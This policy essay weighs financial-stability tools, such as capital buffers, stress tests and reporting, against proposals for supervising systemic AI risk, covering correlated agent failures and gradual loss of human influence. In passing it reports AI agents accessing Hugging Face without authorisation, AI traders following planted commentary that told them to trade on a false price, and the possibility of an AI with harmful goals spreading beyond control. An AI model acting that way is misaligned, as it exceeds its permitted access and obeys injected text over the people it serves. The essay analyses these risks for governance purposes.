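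US administration officials met the signatories to the AI accord on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the signatories as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they will aim to have held the first board committee meetings.

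These layers resemble the internal controls and audits of a large bank. But a bank also has a supervisor who can punish it if those controls and audits fail. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally binding". It also deals only with individual firms. The companies agreed to meet regularly and set standards, but none of the December milestones involves combining the audit results to look for weaknesses the companies share.

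### Proposals aimed at the whole system

In 2023 Ian Bremmer, the founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "technoprudentialism". Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) defines it as identifying and limiting the risks that new technologies pose to global stability before they occur, without stifling innovation. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) outlines three institutions. A scientific panel would assess the risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate change. The United States, China and their largest technology companies would monitor one another under something like an arms-control agreement. A Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, would look for weaknesses across countries and coordinate the response to a crisis.

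The board proposed by Eurasia Group would have a macroprudential aim, but the proposal does not specify what the board would measure or what it could require. Crockett's speech in 2000 also left these points unspecified. Eurasia Group describes macroprudential governance as "operating largely above normal politics", which is hard to reconcile with the changes in FSOC's guidance under successive administrations. The proposal also gives large technology companies a role in keeping the world stable and compares them to systemically important banks, although banks get that label because their failure would be so damaging.

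Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, supplies the measures that Bremmer and Suleyman left out. The plan starts with AI systems that developers use internally, since these are often the most capable and the least regulated. Developers and outside researchers would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and similar problems to a government coordinator, which would pass them to expert groups with plans for responding. The coordinator would also calculate each system's exposure, which Mehta calls effective compute-at-risk:

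exposure = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1. A system scores 1 for autonomy if it acts as independently as any in the industry so far, and 1 for reach if it can affect as many users and other systems as the most widely deployed model. The score is meant to work like risk-weighted assets, so a system with more exposure needs a larger safety buffer. In place of capital, the buffer consists of precautions such as more testing, independent audits, less network access and limits on how fast the developer extends the system's use.

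The multiplication can give very different systems the same score.

| | Compute (FLOP) | Autonomy | Reach | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large model with limited tools and few connections | 10²⁷ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10²⁶ |
| Smaller model with the most autonomy and the widest reach | 10²⁶ | 1 | 1 | 10²⁶ |

The main worry about the large model might be theft, while the smaller one could repeat a mistake across thousands of connected systems before anyone noticed. Better security would help against theft and slower deployment against the spread of mistakes, but a supervisor cannot tell from the score which to require.

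Mehta adds two other measures, though a supervisor could not use either to judge whether theft or a spreading mistake was the greater danger. The first counts hours of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave, and gives less weight to testers who work for the developer or have limited access. In Mehta's example, 1,680 hours of testing count as only 588, against a minimum of 1,000. The second measure is how consistently the system behaves safely under pressure. Developers that disclose less get higher exposure scores, because the coordinator uses the top of the range when it is unsure. This rule raises the example system's exposure from an estimated 3.15 × 10²⁵ to a score of 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts it in the strictest tier.

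Two other parts of the plan copy tools for the whole financial system. Mehta would designate "systemically important AI institutions", whose failure or compromise would affect the rest of the industry, and set stricter requirements for them. A Capability Surge Index would serve the same purpose as the credit-to-GDP gap, tracking how fast the designated developers' total exposure was growing, along with test results for dangerous capabilities and performance on long tasks. When the index rose quickly, the coordinator would have to decide publicly whether to tighten everyone's buffers, as under guided discretion.

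The index measures firms relative to one another, a flaw the Federal Reserve also found in the G-SIB score. Suppose two developers each have a system with compute of 10²⁶ and full reach, and the systems score 1 and 0.5 for autonomy. Their total exposure is 1.5 × 10²⁶. If the first system becomes twice as autonomous, it still scores 1, but the second drops to 0.25. Total exposure falls to 1.25 × 10²⁶ even though the industry's systems have become more autonomous overall. The capability tests might reveal the change, but a fixed scale for autonomy would be safer.

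The most clearly macroprudential part of Mehta's plan is the search for failures that developers have in common. The coordinator would record which developers share training data, cloud providers, software tools or safety tests. It would raise an alert if, for example, the same method for bypassing safeguards worked on systems from two developers within a reporting period. No single developer could easily see such a pattern, and none of the other proposals explains how to find it. Mehta concedes that the necessary measurements do not exist yet and that AI differs from banking in several ways that weaken the comparison.

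Mehta's plan would also leave much of structural AI risk unmeasured. It covers correlated failures and races between developers, but not the risk that worries Kulveit and his co-authors, which is that AI works as intended and institutions stop needing people. A company that replaced most of its staff with a thoroughly tested model would not trigger any of Mehta's alerts.

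## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The proposals that copy financial stability policy rely on an argument from analogy. Finance had a danger that nobody could see by examining one firm at a time, and governments built tools against it. AI may have a danger of the same kind, so similar tools should help. But the financial tools worked, as far as they did, under conditions that AI may not share. The argument needs at least eight premises:

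1. People agree on what the harm is and can recognise it.
2. Losses and protection have a common unit, as they do when capital absorbs losses.
3. Supervisors have audited data.
4. Supervisors can identify the responsible firms, license them and make them comply.
5. Some lever acts on the cause of the danger.
6. A public backstop can limit the damage if prevention fails.
7. The danger develops slowly enough for supervisors to respond.
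8. A crisis makes reform politically possible and leaves time to carry it out.

How well the comparison holds differs between two kinds of structural AI risk. One is correlated failure, in which many AI agents (systems that take actions by themselves) make the same mistake at once because they run on the same model. Only a few organisations can afford to build the best models, so *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that many agents will run on a small number of similar models and share those models' security flaws and biases. Mistakes could also spread between agents that read one another's output, much as losses spread between banks.

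The other is the gradual loss of human influence that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes. A government that raised most of its taxes from AI profits, for example, would depend less on its citizens, as some oil-rich governments already do. This process would involve no crash, no balance sheet and no single firm at fault.

### Agreement, units and data

After a financial crisis, people can check whether customers lost access to credit or payments and whether the economy suffered. Correlated failure among AI agents would be about as easy to recognise. If agents at 300 hospitals put patients in the wrong order on the same morning, the harm would be clear, although someone would have to notice that the 300 incidents had one cause.

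A loss of influence is harder to recognise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain prosperous and keep their formal authority but no longer affect where civilisation goes. It scores human influence from 0 to 1, but only as shorthand, because someone must first judge which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. The same difficulty arises with individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real chatbot use, points out that deferring to an AI is not a problem in itself. For example, someone who follows a chatbot's advice on a tax form may just be saving time.

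Officials regulate financial stability even though it is also hard to define, but they can point to 2008 as an example of what they want to prevent. Oil-rich governments that neglect their citizens partly provide such an example for AI, though they don't show how much loss of influence is too much.

Capital works as a buffer because losses and equity are both amounts of money. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve staff members writing in a personal capacity, gives three reasons why AI agents have no equivalent. First, their harms have no agreed exchange rate, since nobody knows how many mistaken payments equal one leaked medical record. Second, precautions are not interchangeable. A bank can use a dollar of equity against any loss, but extra human reviewers cannot restore deleted data. Third, some harms are irreversible,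 so no reserve can make up for them.

Nagaraj and Lee do adapt a formula that banks use for loans:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost × size of the loan

A £100,000 loan with a 2% chance of default, and a 40% loss if that happens, has an expected loss of £800. For an agent, the corresponding factors are the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and how many people or systems it can reach. If the agent has a probability *h* of causing harm at each step, its probability of causing harm at least once in *T* steps is

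1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

With *h* at 0.1%, that is 2% over 20 steps and 18% over 200. This is why long tasks without human checks are dangerous. But the three factors tend to rise together, because an attacker who tricks an agent may also hide the evidence and widen the agent's access. Multiplying the factors' averages therefore understates the expected harm.

Risk weights are crude conversions too, as supporters of the analogy can point out, but a bank with the wrong risk weights still has some money to cover its losses, whereas 1,000 hours of safety testing cannot cover any losses after a model fails. Money may also be a poor remedy for lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if governments distributed AI profits to citizens, people would depend on the state for income while the state no longer depended on them for taxes.

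The premise about data is more open to change. An auditor can check a bank's accounts partly because assets must equal debts plus equity. Mehta concedes that AI capability has no equivalent equation, and that no market continuously reprices the risk a developer poses, as lenders reprice a bank's risk. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) adds that there is no settled science for testing frontier models. Models outgrow the tests, testers often leave out how uncertain their results are, and a certificate issued today may no longer be accurate if the system changes next week.

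But many of the data that bank supervisors now use exist because regulators demanded them. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) write in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* that in 2008 nobody had an overview of the whole market for structured credit. Regulators have since required firms to report many derivatives trades. Mehta also writes that measuring the links between banks took decades of reporting, and he presents his scheme as a way to start collecting equivalent data for AI.

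Mandatory reporting would work well for some data on AI and less well for other data. Regulators could require hospitals and banks to report which models they depend on, and developers to report incidents, because somebody already knows these facts or could easily find them out. But requiring developers to report a model's autonomy won't produce a reliable measure if nobody knows how to measure it. Even in finance, Danielsson and Uthemann argue, regulators learn which data mattered only after a crisis, and a typical rich country has a systemic crisis in only about one year out of 43. AI has no history of systemic crises to learn from, which is why INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* warns against copying finance's "riskometers".

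Some figures for tracking the loss of influence already exist. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, so a lasting fall would be easy to see. Kulveit and colleagues propose adding the share of national income that goes to AI and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. Measuring AI's share of income would require new accounting rules, and measuring its role in decisions would require honest answers from companies. None of these figures alone would show whether people had lost control or were just working less.

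### Firms that supervisors can reach

A bank needs a licence to operate, and a supervisor can revoke it. American AI developers face much lighter duties. According to Tam's guide to the new rules, *United States*, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Congress has not passed any of the proposed mandatory federal rules. Jayapal's proposed federal charter would come closest to a bank licence. Broadband Breakfast reports that under her framework, executives would have to certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

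Supervisors would at least have few firms to watch, since far fewer companies build leading AI models than run banks. They may also be able to reach developers through their customers. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) predicts that Britain's regime for critical third parties, which are suppliers that many financial firms rely on, will bring major AI and cloud providers under supervision. However, once a developer has published a model for anyone to copy, supervisors cannot use a licence or a customer's contract to recall it.

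Nguyen and his co-authors, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, also doubt that an industry-funded regulator would be independent. They compare it to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the issuers whose securities they rated. They propose funding safety standards entirely from outside the industry and letting developers fund only shared testing tools. Developers would also have to guarantee access to their models, including internal ones. They now grant that access release by release and under confidentiality agreements.

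The national-security problem has no close parallel in finance. An examiner who discovers that a model can disable a power grid has learned something an enemy would want to know. A body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. If intelligence agencies ran it, the public would lose an independent regulator, but if they stayed away, dangerous capabilities could go unexamined. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a small group with security clearance could help improve the tests without writing them. Mehta also worries that the government could use developers' safety reports to spy on them or to punish those that fall out of political favour. He would limit by law what officials may do with the data and make the scheme expire unless legislators renew it.

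Licensing developers would do little about the loss of human influence, because thousands of employers and government departments would decide to replace people with AI, and most would break no rule. Governments already regulate employers through labour and tax law, so compliance is possible in principle. But a supervisor would have to persuade legislators that so many ordinary decisions added up to a danger.

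### Levers that act on the cause

A bank with more equity has to sell fewer assets after a loss, so raising capital requirements directly reduces fire sales. For correlated failures in AI, the obvious counterpart is to spread users across more providers, but *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that this may not be enough.

They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. From each model's trades, they removed the part that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left. The remaining behaviour was more alike among more capable models, while having the same provider made no significant difference. This matters because similar mistakes do not cancel out. If *N* agents each have a leftover variance of *σ*² and an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average is

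*σ*²(1 − *ρ*) ÷ *N* + *σ*²*ρ*

Adding agents shrinks only the first term. In the experiment, the variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 however many agents were added. By the formula, ten agents would reduce it to about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if they were independent.

Similar behaviour is not always harmful. In simulated markets, the agents kept prices closer to true values when their information was sound. In markets with only AI traders, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline when every agent read commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the result partly reflects their willingness to follow instructions. Ross and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds outside finance, and seven models are a small sample.

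Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any single model. That would help if one provider released a faulty update, even if it did little about behavior that all capable models share. But their analysis includes a case in which agents with different models defer to one another more under stress and so begin to act alike. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) objects that macroprudential tools were designed for human failure, not for failures that emerge between agents. The objection is only partly fair, since finance has long dealt with traders whose risk limits made them all sell together, though its remedies for that were also imperfect.

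To counter the loss of influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenues and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They call such limits stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the greater the reward for evading it. Countries that adopted the limits could also fall behind those that did not. Many financial rules also lose some of their effect when activity moves beyond their reach, but they can still be worth having. For example, foreign branches offset only about a third of the effect of British capital requirements. But nobody has comparable evidence for a tax on AI, and Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a plausible plan for stopping the loss of influence.

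### When prevention fails

In March 2020 the Federal Reserve could keep buying Treasuries until the market worked again. Mehta concedes that no institution could do the equivalent if an AI system with harmful goals spread out of control. Nagaraj and Lee claim to prove that no amount of monitoring can replace prevention when a harm is irreversible. Their proof assumes that a reviewer cannot stop the irreversible action in time, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Some actions can be delayed to give a reviewer that time. A bank, for example, could hold an agent's large payments for an hour so that a person could check them. Where delay is impractical, prevention means denying the agent the ability to take the action, such as deleting the only copy of a hospital's records.

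Many correlated failures would be reversible, though, and a backstop is possible for those. Developers can withdraw a faulty version, and users can switch to another system or to people. *The AI Resilience Gap* advises firms to distinguish real fallbacks from fictional ones. A manual fallback is fictional if the company has dismissed the staff who knew how to do the work, and a second supplier doesn't help if it runs the same model.

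If people lost influence, their backstop would be government, through elections and redistribution. These work today, and Kulveit and colleagues think intervention is still possible, but they worry that the process would weaken the institutions people would need to reverse it. Voters could lose their power over a government that no longer needed them, whereas a central bank can still create money during a bank run.

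AI risks can also develop faster than the financial risks these tools were designed for. Credit booms take years, so regulators can give banks up to 12 months to build a countercyclical buffer. Liquidity rules aim to keep a bank going for 30 days while governments organise help. INSEAD Knowledge contrasts those 30 days with a response time of at most one day for a serious AI crisis. Mehta acknowledges that AI capabilities advance over weeks or quarters, which leaves little time for supervisors' judgment. He would therefore set some thresholds in advance and tighten controls at once if a model crossed one in a test. This is reasonable, but it only covers dangers that somebody thought to test for. The speed of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse suggests that finance needs more arrangements of this kind too.

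People could lose influence slowly enough for any committee to have time to respond. But no particular day would require a decision, and inaction bias is strongest when there is no deadline. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that, with military systems, people may not notice small reductions in human control until they have already given up their authority.

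The last premise is that a crisis creates the will to act, as it did in 2009. In July 2026 many AI agents accessed the software platform Hugging Face without authorisation, which Baker Botts says raised significant concern. By early December the federal response consisted mainly of a Federal Trade Commission investigation, a voluntary accord and a task force. The accord is one page long, and the task force, created in October, had 120 days to report, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

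It is too early to conclude that the political window has closed. The Dodd-Frank Act became law 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Yet some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI, to protect their committees' authority.

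Correlated failures may keep producing warnings of this kind if the early failures are small, but a gradual loss of influence might never produce one. In that case, reformers would have to act on statistics and argument. Central bankers at the BIS tried roughly this before 2008, with little success.

### Ratios without sound measurement

Mehta himself raises the most serious objection to his plan. Its scores are estimates built on other estimates, so its ratios and tiers could look rigorous without the conditions that make such tools work, and could make people feel safer than they are. He replies that he is borrowing the function of the Basel rules, not their form. He would treat the scores as provisional, and would test and correct them in exercises before anyone relied on them.

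Finance gives good reason to take the objection seriously. Bear Stearns, Dexia and Credit Suisse all reported satisfactory capital ratios shortly before they collapsed or needed rescue, and those ratios came from audited accounts in a common currency. Mehta's scores would have neither advantage. Developers could also influence the scores, as banks do their ratios when they choose favourable assumptions for their risk models.

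He proposes to copy Basel's remedy for that, a floor that stops the results of banks' own models from falling below 72.5% of the standard calculation. An AI developer would publish its own score next to one from a standard table, so outsiders could compare them. This would discourage wishful scoring, but the standard method for banks is based on long experience of loan losses, while the AI table would at first contain only experts' opinions.

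A safer rule would let a bad score justify stricter precautions, but would let a good score justify looser ones only after the measure had proved reliable. That would give up part of the counter-cyclical design, which relaxes requirements when progress slows. It would fit the advice of Nguyen and his co-authors, who recommend placing only provisional confidence in early evaluations. They would certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of one model's result on one day.

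### Which tools transfer best

The table ranks the financial tools by how much of their function could carry over to AI. The order is a judgment based on the eight premises, since nobody has tried most of these tools on AI.

| Rank | Financial tool | Version for AI | Correlated failure | Loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reporting of exposures | Records of incidents and of who depends on which model | Well | Partly |
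| 2 | Macroprudential authority | Public body that looks across the industry and explains its decisions | Well | Partly |
| 3 | Designation | Stricter duties for providers that many services need | Well | Poorly |
| 4 | Living wills | Fallback and shutdown plans that users and developers practise | Fairly well | Poorly |
| 5 | Stress tests | Joint exercises across developers and users | Fairly well | Poorly |
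| 6 | Countercyclical buffer | Precautions that tighten when capabilities advance quickly | Uncertain | Poorly |
| 7 | Capital and risk weights | Safety buffers set by a score | Poorly | Not at all |
| 8 | Lender of last resort | No equivalent for irreversible harm | Poorly | Not at all |

Reporting and a system-wide authority rank highest because they don't require a common unit of measurement or an identifiable culprit. A statistical office could track labour's share of income, and a public body could have a duty to explain what the figures meant. But that body could do little more than warn, and the Dutch response to the ESRB showed how easily a government can avoid acting on a recommendation by giving reasons for not following it.

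Designation requires a measure of dependence, which is easier to obtain than a measure of how dangerous a model is. Stress tests would be most useful in reverse, with examiners starting from a disaster, such as every hospital losing its scheduling agents, and working backwards to what could cause it. Nagaraj and Lee think this approach matters even more for AI than for banks, because nobody can list all the ways an attacker might use an agent.

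Their ranking of capital agrees with the table, but Mehta's would not, since risk-weighted buffers are central to his plan. The disagreement is partly about what a buffer is for. Even a rough score could make developers spend more on testing riskier systems, but it could not serve as a reserve that absorbs harm after a failure, as capital does for a bank.
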